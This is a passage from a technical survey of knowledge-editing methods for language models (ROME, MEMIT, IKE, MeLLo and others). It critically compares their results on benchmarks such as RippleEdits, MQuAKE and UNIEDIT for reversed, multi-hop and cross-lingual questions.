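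- **Reversed relation.** The question runs from the new object back to the subject. If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, "Who is the son of Babur?" should yield "Nebaioth". Yao and colleagues used only relations such as spouse, parent and sibling, because moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome has no sensible reverse question.
- **One further step.** The answer requires the new fact and one other. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the city he lived in as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

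The third test included a question only if the unedited model's ten most probable answers contained the second fact (here, that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor). A failure is therefore less likely to mean that the model lacked that fact, though a model can rank an answer tenth and never give it.

Two methods in the table, SERAC and T-Patcher, leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a small second model answers. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last layer for each mistake it corrects. FT-L again means fine-tuning at the layer that ROME edits, and IKE is the standard version of in-context editing. All figures are percentages.

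| Model and method | Synonym | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, FT-L | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| SERAC | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| T-Patcher | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| MEND | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 44.6 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| MEMIT | 31.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| IKE | 85.5 | 96.5 | 59.0 |

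In the same experiments, ROME on GPT-J scored 94.9 on zsRE paraphrases and 86.6 on CounterFact paraphrases, so its score falls by about 50 points when a synonym replaces the subject. The ROME formula makes such a drop likely, because "ping-pong" produces a different key from "table tennis" and the edit may have only a fraction of its full effect there.

The high synonym scores of FT-L and T-Patcher are less impressive than they look, because a method that changes nearly every similar answer will also change the answers for synonyms. On CounterFact with GPT-J, FT-L left 1.0 percent of unrelated predictions unchanged, and T-Patcher left 8.4 percent unchanged.

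### Is a failed reversal the edit's fault?

Yao and colleagues conclude that most methods edit a relation in one direction only. IKE is the exception, but its task is easier because its prompt already states that Nebaioth's father is Babur, and the model can find the answer there.

The formula predicts that ROME will fail here. The reversed question mentions Babur and not Nebaioth, so its keys probably have a factor near 0 and the edit barely affects them. ROME's 46.4 percent is therefore puzzling, since the edit should leave the score about where it was before. Yao and colleagues give no score for the unedited model. If they scored names with teacher forcing, some of the credit may not have depended on the edit, particularly for relatives who share a surname, as in a sample question that asks for the sister of Marian Clairmont (Claire Clairmont). MEND's score of zero doesn't fit this explanation,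 so it remains a guess.

Ordinary training has the same weakness, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often can't supply A when asked about B. Some reversed questions also have more than one right answer. Humayun was a son of the Mughal emperor Babur, for example, and is still a correct answer after an edit about Nebaioth. A fair test would first ask the unedited model reversed questions about true facts that it can state in the forward direction. The result would count against the edit only if the edited model scored lower than that. Without this comparison, the test shows that an edited model lacks the reversed fact, but not that the editing method caused the failure.

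### One further step, scored more strictly

On the third test, ROME and MEMIT score within five points of IKE on GPT-J, which suggests that a weight edit supports reasoning nearly as well as a sentence in the prompt. The gap was wider when Wang, Liang and colleagues tested four other models with 7 billion parameters each on 1,037 of the same questions and reported how often the whole answer matched exactly. With edits and questions both in English, ROME scored between 0 and 2.3 percent, MEMIT between 0 and 1.7 percent, and IKE between 11.8 and 50.7 percent.

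They also reported F1, which gives partial credit for tokens that the answer shares with the correct one. ROME scored 31.1 on Baichuan2, the strongest of the four models in both languages. KN, a method that amplifies individual neurons, scored 31.6 on the same model, although none of its edits produced an exact match even on the prompt used for the edit. A model can therefore score about 31 without having learned the new fact. The 50.9 percent that Yao and colleagues report for ROME may include similar partial credit. The two studies also used different models, and Wang, Liang and colleagues reused the questions unchanged, so their models may have lacked some of the second facts.

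*UNIEDIT*, a newer benchmark by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), does include the unedited model. It contains 311,000 records generated from Wikidata, with questions that use synonyms, reverse the relation, add further steps or combine these. The table gives percentage scores for these related questions, pooled together, and for the prompt used for the edit. AlphaEdit, a later method related to MEMIT, confines the weight change to directions that existing keys hardly use. GRACE stores edits outside the weights and applies one only when the model's internal state is close to a stored state.

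| Method | GPT-J, related questions | Llama-3.1-8B, related questions | Llama-3.1-8B, efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.0 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 45.3 | 51.4 | 75.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 55.1 | 84.1 |
| GRACE | 33.2 | 51.9 | 99.9 |
| SERAC | 81.3 | 83.7 | 99.0 |
| IKE | 79.1 | 89.5 | 93.5 |

The unedited scores are high because the edits install true facts, some of which the models already contain. Compared with those scores, ROME adds nothing on Llama-3.1 and AlphaEdit adds three points. ROME also fails to install many of the facts, which partly explains its low score. GRACE answers almost every edited prompt correctly but gains nothing on related questions, so failed edits don't explain its result.

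SERAC did badly on all three of Yao and colleagues' tests but well on those of Chen and colleagues, who credit its training on examples of edits. Its score on related questions fell considerably when they trained it on a single field of knowledge. Their chart of the separate tests gives no exact figures for reversal. Most methods did worse when a question combined a synonym with a reversed relation and a further step.

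### Other attributes, distracting sentences and other tasks

Yao and colleagues' specificity tests cover three kinds of side effect. The first checks whether an edit changes other attributes of its subject. If an edit turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a soccer player, the country he represents should stay the same. The second puts the edit sentence before a neighborhood prompt, as CounterFact+ does. The third measures accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, after 100 edits in a row. The results are for GPT-J, in percent.

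| Method | Other attributes | Distracting edit sentence | Other task (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 12.9 | 9.5 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| T-Patcher | 91.5 | 17.6 | 75.0 |
| ROME | 78.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 86.8 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| IKE | 84.1 | 66.0 | 75.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude from the first column that current methods rarely affect a subject's other attributes. The attention study by Wang, Tang and colleagues suggests otherwise, since a ROME edit on the same model made the edited object more probable than the true answer on most prompts about such attributes. Yao and colleagues wrote full questions and checked whether the answer stayed the same, while Wang, Tang and colleagues used unfinished sentences and compared two probabilities. The result from Wang, Tang and colleagues is stronger evidence of damage because it includes the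 unedited model's score and focuses on the word that the edit promotes. In *UNIEDIT*, ROME scored 95.1 percent for specificity on Llama-3.1, but that figure combines questions about other attributes with questions unrelated to the edit.

SERAC and T-Patcher also fail the distracting-sentence test, but the size of the failures is harder to judge because the table has no unedited baseline. Oddly, IKE scores 66.0 on this test and 35.6 on CounterFact's ordinary neighborhood prompts, although its prompt contains the edit in both cases. An extra copy of the edit sentence is unlikely to make a model less distractible, so the two tests are probably not on the same scale.

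After 100 edits, models edited with ROME, MEND and FT-L score within about two points of the 50 percent expected from guessing on PIQA. MEMIT scores about as high as the methods that leave the original weights unchanged. These scores measure accumulated damage and don't isolate the effect of a single edit on an unrelated task.

### Editing in English, asking in Chinese

To test transfer between languages, Wang, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 1,037 zsRE test records into Chinese, and three translators corrected about 6 percent of them. Each edit used one language, but the rephrased questions, unrelated questions and questions needing a further reasoning step were asked in both. The test can therefore measure separately whether an English edit carries the new fact over to Chinese and whether it changes the Chinese answers to unrelated questions.

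The next table gives Baichuan2's exact-match percentages on paraphrased prompts, because the efficacy figures for Chinese edits look unreliable. After Chinese edits with ROME, the model answered 19.4 percent of the original edit prompts correctly but 83.7 percent of their Chinese paraphrases, and a paraphrase should not be that much easier than the original.

| Edit language and method | Paraphrase, English | Paraphrase, Chinese | Specificity, English | Specificity, Chinese |
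|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, fine-tuning | 0.0 | 3.5 | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| English, ROME | 59.9 | 7.5 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| English, MEMIT | 73.2 | 11.1 | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| English, IKE | 70.3 | 95.9 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| Chinese, fine-tuning | 0.0 | 7.0 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Chinese, ROME | 1.1 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Chinese, MEMIT | 1.4 | 88.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Chinese, IKE | 69.7 | 96.0 | 51.9 | 50.6 |

Most new facts added with ROME and MEMIT do not transfer to the other language. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 11.1 percent of Chinese paraphrases after an English edit, and to 1.4 percent of English paraphrases after a Chinese edit. IKE edits transfer well, with all four models giving the new answer to between 70 and 99 percent of Chinese paraphrases after an English edit. However, specificity in Chinese was low after the same edits, at between 5 and 47 percent.

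Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found even less transfer between languages in *CLM-Bench*. They wrote 1,010 false facts about subjects such as Chinese literature and history, partly because translated English benchmarks contain few subjects that matter to Chinese speakers, and installed 1,000 at a time. On Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, MEMIT edits made in English scored 75.5 percent on English prompts and 44.4 percent on the corresponding Chinese prompts. Edits made in Chinese scored 63.2 percent on Chinese prompts and 19.6 percent on English ones.

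Results for PMET, another locate-then-edit method in the study, undermine the apparent advantage of English edits over Chinese ones in these figures. With PMET, the same model scored between 41.8 and 43.2 in Chinese and between 19.5 and 19.9 in English, whichever language Hu and colleagues used for the edits. PMET's edits apparently had almost no effect, so its scores are roughly what an unedited model would get. Measured from that baseline, MEMIT's transfer is about one point from English to Chinese and zero from Chinese to English.

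Side effects spread to other languages more easily than the edited facts do. In the 2023 study, English fine-tuning left fewer unrelated answers unchanged in Chinese than in English on all four models, by 17 to 23 points. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with English MEMIT edits on all four of their models, with gaps of 2 to 19 points. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since the Chinese answers in the 2023 study are longer and so have more tokens that can change. Still, a specificity test in the language of the edit can clearly miss damage in other languages.

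### Why the new fact stays in one language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured the factor a(k) from the ROME formula for the same subject in different languages. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English on CounterFact. Efficacy is again the percentage of prompts on which the new object is more probable than the true one.

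| | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, efficacy | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| ROME, efficacy | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| ROME, factor a(k) | 1 | 0.212 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.086 |

An English edit about the Louvre would thus give its Chinese name about 9 percent of the push. The efficacy scores don't track the factor closely. ROME does better in German than in English, which transfer alone can't explain. The model may have favored the true answer less strongly in German before the edit.

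A small factor is only one of two obstacles. Let r₁ be the push that an English edit writes and r₂ the push that an edit in the other language would write. The English edit delivers a·r₁. Split r₂ into γr₁, the part that points along r₁, and r⊥, the part at right angles to it. The squared shortfall relative to the English push is then

‖r₂ − a·r₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − a)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

For Chinese, the average values are γ = 0.297, a = 0.086 and ‖r⊥‖/‖r₁‖ = 0.966, so the two terms are about 0.04 and 0.93. Even a perfect factor would remove less than 5 percent of the shortfall.

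Verma and colleagues checked this by training the model to give a subject similar internal states in every language. The Chinese factor rose from 0.086 to 0.579, but efficacy rose only from 33.6 to 39.5. In German the factor rose from 0.212 to 0.858, and efficacy fell from 72.6 to 61.2. The training raised the factor too far by their own formula, because the new factor is well above γ in all four languages and so the first term grew. The training also lowered scores on XNLI, a test of reasoning in several languages, by 4 to 8 points.

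The large perpendicular component is somewhat expected, because the English edit promotes the word "Rome" and the Chinese edit promotes a different word. It also predicts little about individual facts. The correlation between the total shortfall and the loss from editing in English instead of the language of the question was between 0.11 and 0.22.

*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can carry over to languages not used in the edits. A simpler remedy is to make each edit in every language needed. Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts into Llama-3 in both Chinese and English. The edits scored 63.2 percent in Chinese and 72.7 percent in English, nearly the same as when each language was edited separately. On Mistral-7B, however, Chinese edits scored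 about 7 percent with or without the English ones.

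## Facts that follow from the edit: RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Yao and colleagues' portability test adds one step of reasoning to an edited fact. Two larger benchmarks from the same year test more. RippleEdits covers six kinds of facts that an edit should change or leave alone, and MQuAKE has questions that chain up to four facts. On both benchmarks, models that could repeat a new fact still got most questions about its consequences wrong. Methods that keep the new fact outside the weights generally did better.

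### The six criteria of RippleEdits

If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and the edit's severity as the number of facts in that set. Moving Rome to France is a high-severity edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language that people in Rome speak. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts.

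RippleEdits tests facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The table illustrates the benchmark's six criteria with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because siblinghood runs both ways | Robustness |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Robustness |
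| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded it | Robustness |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | Robustness |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before | Specificity |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | Specificity |

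The last answer is open to dispute. One of Cohen and colleagues' rules for deriving new facts gives siblings the same mother, so a new sibling for Prince could also imply a new mother.

The facts in RippleEdits come from Wikidata and cover 54 relations, with rules and question templates written by hand. The 2,000 recent edits install true facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022, which older models could not have learned. The 1,000 random edits and 1,000 popular edits install false facts, and the subjects of the popular edits had some of the most viewed pages on Wikipedia. That makes 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. With 19 to 27 questions per edit, there are about 98,000 questions in total. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that all made sense.

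Some papers use "ripple effect" differently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean unwanted damage to other facts, especially those whose internal representations resemble the edited fact's. An editing method should eliminate this damage, whereas four of the six criteria in RippleEdits require the edit to spread.

### Which questions count

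Cohen and colleagues score a method only on successful edits, meaning that the model gives the new object when asked for it. They also drop questions about facts that the model didn't know before the edit. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for example, they check that the model can name the new parent's children. These checks make a wrong answer less likely to come from a failed edit or a gap in the model's knowledge, neither of which Yao and colleagues' test could fully rule out.

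On GPT-J, the filter left an average of 801 of the 2,000 recent edits and 33 percent of their questions. It left 760 of the 1,000 popular edits and 76 percent of their questions. Each method also has its own set of successful edits, so a gap of a few points between two methods may come from differences in the questions.

The filter also supplies a baseline for the specificity criteria. The unedited model answered all the remaining questions correctly, so any score below 100 percent after an edit shows damage from the edit.

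Cohen and colleagues score an answer by letting the model write up to 20 tokens and checking for any known name of the right object. The model has to produce the answer itself, which is harder than ranking two words or completing an answer under teacher forcing. But a text still counts as correct if it names a wrong object along with the right one. If a question has several right answers, naming one is enough.

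### How far weight edits spread

Average accuracy for MEND, ROME and MEMIT was between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the group of facts. Two easy criteria, subject aliasing and preservation, raise these averages. For example, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6 on popular facts, but it scored 100 on both of these criteria and averaged 24.4 on the other four. Preservation scores are also unreliable, since the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits. For the same model and method, the preservation score was 100 on popular facts but 20 on random facts.

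The next table gives the four harder criteria for GPT-2 XL, in percent, averaged over the three groups of facts.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The low relation specificity scores may be the most serious result. After a single ROME edit, the model lost the right answer to more than 60 percent of the questions about the subject's other properties. This loss agrees with the attention study by Wang, Tang and colleagues rather than with Yao and colleagues' higher scores.

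The aliasing scores, in contrast, were at least 86.8 percent in every setting, far above ROME's 37.4 percent on Yao and colleagues' synonym questions. The filter probably explains much of the gap, since it drops aliases under which the model didn't know the old fact. Also, the right answer to an aliasing question is the object the edit installed, so a model can pass by repeating that object too readily.

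Edits to well-known subjects had much less effect on the facts that follow from them. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 percent for logical generalization on random facts and 5.5 percent on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. The model may also have learned those related facts directly from its training text. If the text often states who someone's sister is, the model doesn't need to work this out from who their mother is, so an edit to the mother leaves the stored fact about the sister in place.

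ROME's accuracy rose with model size across six models ranging from 345 million to 20 billion parameters, but none of its averages exceeded 66 percent.

To see what happens when an edit fails to spread, Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of 200 wrong answers into three types:

| Model and method | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
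| GPT-2 XL, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In most failures, the edit changed the model's answer without correcting it, rather than leaving the old fact in place. On the two larger models, in-context editing mainly led the model to give no answer, while ROME more often produced false statements, which are more likely to mislead a user.

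### Stating the new fact in the prompt

RippleEdits uses a simpler form of in-context editing than IKE, without worked examples. One sentence beginning with "Imagine that" states the new fact before the question. Averaged over the three groups of facts, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 82.8 percent on recent facts, 90.3 on random facts and 77.7 on popular facts. Cohen and colleagues could not try weight edits on GPT-3 because they had no access to its weights.

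GPT-3's weakness was logical generalization, where it scored 33.3 percent on recent facts and 31.0 percent on popular ones. In a sample of 100 such questions, it gave no answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA. In-context editing requires a reasonably capable model. Cohen and colleagues could test at most a fifth of the edits in each group on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so they left these models out of the comparison.

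In-context editing also preserved the subject's other properties better. On popular facts, its relation specificity on LLaMA was 78.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for ROME. But RippleEdits has no questions about neighboring subjects, where CounterFact+ and Yao and colleagues had shown that an edit sentence in the prompt does the most harm. Its lead in RippleEdits is therefore good evidence that its edits spread to related facts, but little evidence of its overall specificity.

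### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (2023), by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, uses longer chains. One of its questions asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The case contains two edits:

| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow (not edited) |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

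The answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing. To answer correctly, the model has to apply the first edit, recall a true fact about James Watt that the original question never required, and then apply the second edit. The question names only WALL-E, so the model has to supply James Watt and the University of Glasgow itself.

The main test set, MQuAKE-CF-3k, has 3,000 counterfactual cases, with 1,000 each for chains of two, three and four facts. Each case includes between one and four edits. A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real-world changes, with one edit per case and almost always two or three facts in the chain. Each case has three phrasings of its question, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

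Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the counterfactual cases with the old answer. After editing, it gave the new answer in 7.4 percent of cases with ROME and 7.0 percent with MEMIT. Yet it recalled 88.3 percent of the individual edited facts after ROME and 96.2 percent after MEMIT, so failed edits explain little of the drop. GPT-J's limited ability to answer such questions also explains little of it, because the 40.5 percent score before editing already reflects that limit.

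Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised ROME's score to 19.9 percent. Once the model has written "James Watt", the next step is an ordinary question about a subject named in the text. The improvement suggests that some edited facts are available to the model but that it doesn't use them when it has to answer immediately.

Counting a case as passed when the model answers any of its three wordings correctly raises the scores. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025) reports that one method on GPT-J passed 15.0 percent of cases but answered only 6.9 percent of individual questions correctly. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. This detects lucky guesses, but it applies only to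 methods that write out their steps.

### Facts stored in the wrong layer

A model that answers directly has to work through the chain internally. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models identify the intermediate subject in early layers and look up the next fact about it in later ones. An edit to an early layer may therefore come too early to affect the second lookup. The formula for ROME suggests the same problem. The edit to the University of Glasgow takes effect where the model computes a key similar to the university's, but the university's name isn't in the question. By the time the model has identified the university internally, the computation may already have passed the edited layer.

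*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) similarly found that models retrieve facts about unnamed subjects from deeper feed-forward layers than they use for single-fact questions. Its method, IFMET, therefore edits both shallow and deep layers. *CaKE* (2025) reports that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early layers.

To test the effect of depth, He and colleagues used ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J. They took two-fact questions from MQuAKE, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" In 240 cases they edited the first fact, for example by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so that the answer became France. In 359 cases they edited the second, for example by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. They included sample questions with short answers in the prompt to encourage the model to answer without writing out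 steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on a reworded question about the edited fact alone and on the two-fact question.

| Edited layers | First fact edited: reworded question | First fact edited: two-fact question | Second fact edited: reworded question | Second fact edited: two-fact question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
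| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Editing the first fact in a question works best in an early layer, and editing the second works best in a late one. The same fact can come first in one question and second in another, so no single layer suits both.

Late edits also often fail when the question is reworded. He et al. compared the subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts for 500 cases. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for keys that point in the same direction, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. They used the ordinary cosine rather than the weighted factor a(k), but a(k) should usually fall when the cosine does.

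Dividing two-fact accuracy by accuracy on the reworded question roughly corrects for this weakness. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio rises from 5 to 36 percent for edits to the second fact and falls from 31 to 10 percent for edits to the first. The depth of the edit therefore affects two-fact accuracy even apart from the loss under rewording.

Sometimes the edited model stops one step too early and gives the new object as its final answer. In the example, it would answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". He and colleagues measured how often this blocks the right answer by counting correct answers before and after removing the intermediate answer from the model's output. The count rose only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model, but from 85 to 121 after an edit in layer 5 to the first fact. The edited model could thus produce many of the final answers, but it ranked the edit's new object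 above them. This fits the earlier finding that ROME gives that object a far higher probability than the objects of ordinary facts have.

### Copying the fact into several layers

He and colleagues tried to solve the depth problem by writing the same fact into six layers. This raised two-fact accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of edit, from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. But the neighborhood score on 100 CounterFact records fell from 76.3 to 17.0. The measure of text variety fell from 620.9 to 289.8, about the level that Meng and colleagues called a complete failure of generation. In their abstract, He and colleagues say the method trades off "some specificity", which understates the damage.

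The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, since it comes entirely from edits to the second fact. For those edits, the right answer to the two-fact question is the new object itself, such as Spain. A model that answers "Spain" to almost any question about a location would pass, and the neighborhood score of 17.0 indicates that the edited model behaves somewhat like this. When the edit concerned the first fact, repeating the new object did not help, and accuracy fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent. Asking which country some other building is in would help to distinguish reasoning from repetition.

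The same problem affects parts of the two benchmarks. In RippleEdits, the right answer is the edit's object for subject aliasing and compositionality II, but usually a different object for compositionality I. In MQuAKE, the right answer is the edit's object whenever an edit changes the last fact in the chain, as in the WALL-E case. An edit that spreads too far can therefore raise a robustness score, and only a specificity test on the same model would detect the spread.

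### Similar gradients

Depth doesn't explain why an edit reaches some related facts about a subject and misses others. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit spreads to facts that depend on the weights in a similar way. For an original fact x and a related fact y, with questions q and answers a, they compute

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

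If the two gradients point the same way, a small weight change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. If they are at right angles, the second answer's probability barely changes.

The measure is closely related to the factor in the ROME formula. For one token in one feed-forward matrix, the gradient is δkᵀ, where k is the key and δ is the change in the module's output that would most increase the answer's probability. The cosine between two such gradients is then

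cos(δₓ, δ_y) · cos(kₓ, k_y)

An edit therefore spreads correctly to a related question only if that question has a key similar to the edited question's and its answer needs a similar push. Suppose an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, and someone asks which language visitors hear in the streets around it. The Louvre's key may be almost the same as in the edited question, so the edit delivers its full push. But that push favors "Rome", and the correct answer is "Italian".

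Qin and colleagues found what they call over-ripple errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the edited model tended to answer a question about his language with "Syria" instead of "Arabic". On questions of this kind, the edited fact's gradient was much closer to the gradient for the wrong answer than to the gradient for the right one.

Tests of GradSim used RippleEdits, mostly its popular facts, with ROME and MEMIT as the editing methods and GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 as the models. GradSim correlated with how well an edit spread, with a correlation of up to 0.85. There was no significant correlation for preservation and relation specificity, where the answer should stay the same. For facts edited in English or Chinese and tested in the other language, GradSim was close to zero, which fits the poor transfer between languages in earlier studies.

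The correlation calls for some caution because the results form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A difference between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. They also acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link and offer no way to repair an edit. GradSim can indicate whether an edit is likely to affect another answer, but not whether that answer should change.

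### MeLLo: editing through an external memory

Zhong, Wu and colleagues proposed a method of their own, MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged. It keeps the new facts as sentences in a memory, and a prompt with worked examples tells the model to break a question into smaller ones. A separate retrieval model then finds the sentence closest in meaning to each smaller question. For the WALL-E question, the process works as follows:

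1. The model asks who created WALL-E and gives a tentative answer, Andrew Stanton. The retrieved sentence says James Watt, so the model notices the conflict and changes its answer.
2. It asks who employed James Watt and answers the University of Glasgow. No stored fact contradicts this, so the answer stands.
3. It asks where the university has its headquarters and answers Glasgow. The memory says Beijing, which becomes the final answer.

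This avoids the difficulties with weight edits. Every step names its subject, so the model doesn't have to find an edited fact through an unnamed intermediate one. The edited facts also can't damage other facts in the weights. However, the model has to generate several rounds of text for each question, and every round can go wrong. The model may break the question up badly, retrieve the wrong sentence or fail to detect a conflict.

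Simon and Ewetz reran MeLLo and took the scores for ROME and MEMIT from earlier work. They also tested their own method, CHECK, which assigns a type (person, place or thing) to the input and output of each relation in a chain. If the types don't match, it reorders the steps or asks the model for a new chain. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

| Model and method | MQuAKE-CF-3k | Without conflicting edits | MQuAKE-T |
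|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 7.6 | | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 8.1 | | 10.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.0 | 17.2 | 32.8 |
| CHECK | 42.3 | 56.6 | 78.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, ROME | 8.4 | | 5.0 |
| MEMIT | 7.6 | | 1.7 |
| MeLLo | 9.9 | 9.8 | 68.5 |
| CHECK | 47.6 | 63.7 | 81.6 |

MeLLo is far ahead of the weight edits on real changes, but its advantage is much smaller on counterfactual chains, particularly on Vicuna-7B, where it leads ROME by only 1.5 points. An external memory therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The large improvement with CHECK, which also stores edits outside the weights, suggests that small models struggle mostly with planning the steps and deciding when an edit applies. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, likewise call the fixed step-by-step design brittle, because a small retrieval error can spoil the rest of the chain.

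### Faults in MQuAKE

The column "Without conflicting edits" is included because some cases in MQuAKE-CF-3k contradict each other. Suppose one case changes WALL-E's creator to James Watt, while a second, invented case asks about the employer of WALL-E's creator and still expects an answer based on Andrew Stanton. If both cases share a memory, a method that applies every edit correctly will be marked wrong on the second.

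Removing the conflicting cases leaves 2,002 of the original 3,000, so the fault affects a third of the set. On GPT-J, CHECK scores 42.3 percent on the full set and 56.6 percent on the smaller one. If its accuracy on the 2,002 remaining cases was the same in both runs, it passed about 14 percent of the removed cases. Some of these may have been harder even without the conflicts, since a case with more edits has more chances to conflict with another.

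The conflicts lower scores most when methods are tested with the edits from many cases in place at once, and they may lower an accurate method's score more than a poor one's. Removing the conflicting cases raised MeLLo's score by only about two points on GPT-J and not at all on Vicuna-7B. On both models, the five memory-based methods that Simon and Ewetz compared ranked the same after the removal as before, so the conflicts distorted the size of the differences between methods more than their order.

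In September 2024, Zhong, Wu and colleagues corrected the dataset and their results. *MQuAKE* originally reported that GPT-J answered 43.4 percent of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.6 percent after ROME edits. The corrected figures are the 40.5 and 7.4 percent given above. The correction barely changes the main conclusion about weight edits, but comparisons between memory-based methods on the old data need more care. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, argue that multi-hop editing can advance only with reliable evaluations. *CaKE* tests its method on both the original set and a second version, MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2, so scores labeled "MQuAKE" are comparable only if they come from the same version.

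## Reworded questions, added context and expressed doubt

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test models on facts that follow from an edit. An edit can also fail on the edited fact itself if a user words the question differently, asks it in the middle of a conversation or objects to the answer. CounterFact's paraphrase score covers little of this.

### What the paraphrase score leaves out

CounterFact's paraphrase prompts keep the subject's name, so the edit still has most of its effect. The prompts are also short, with at most one unrelated sentence in front, as in "An addition was constructed in 1917. Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in". The model can pass without writing the new object.

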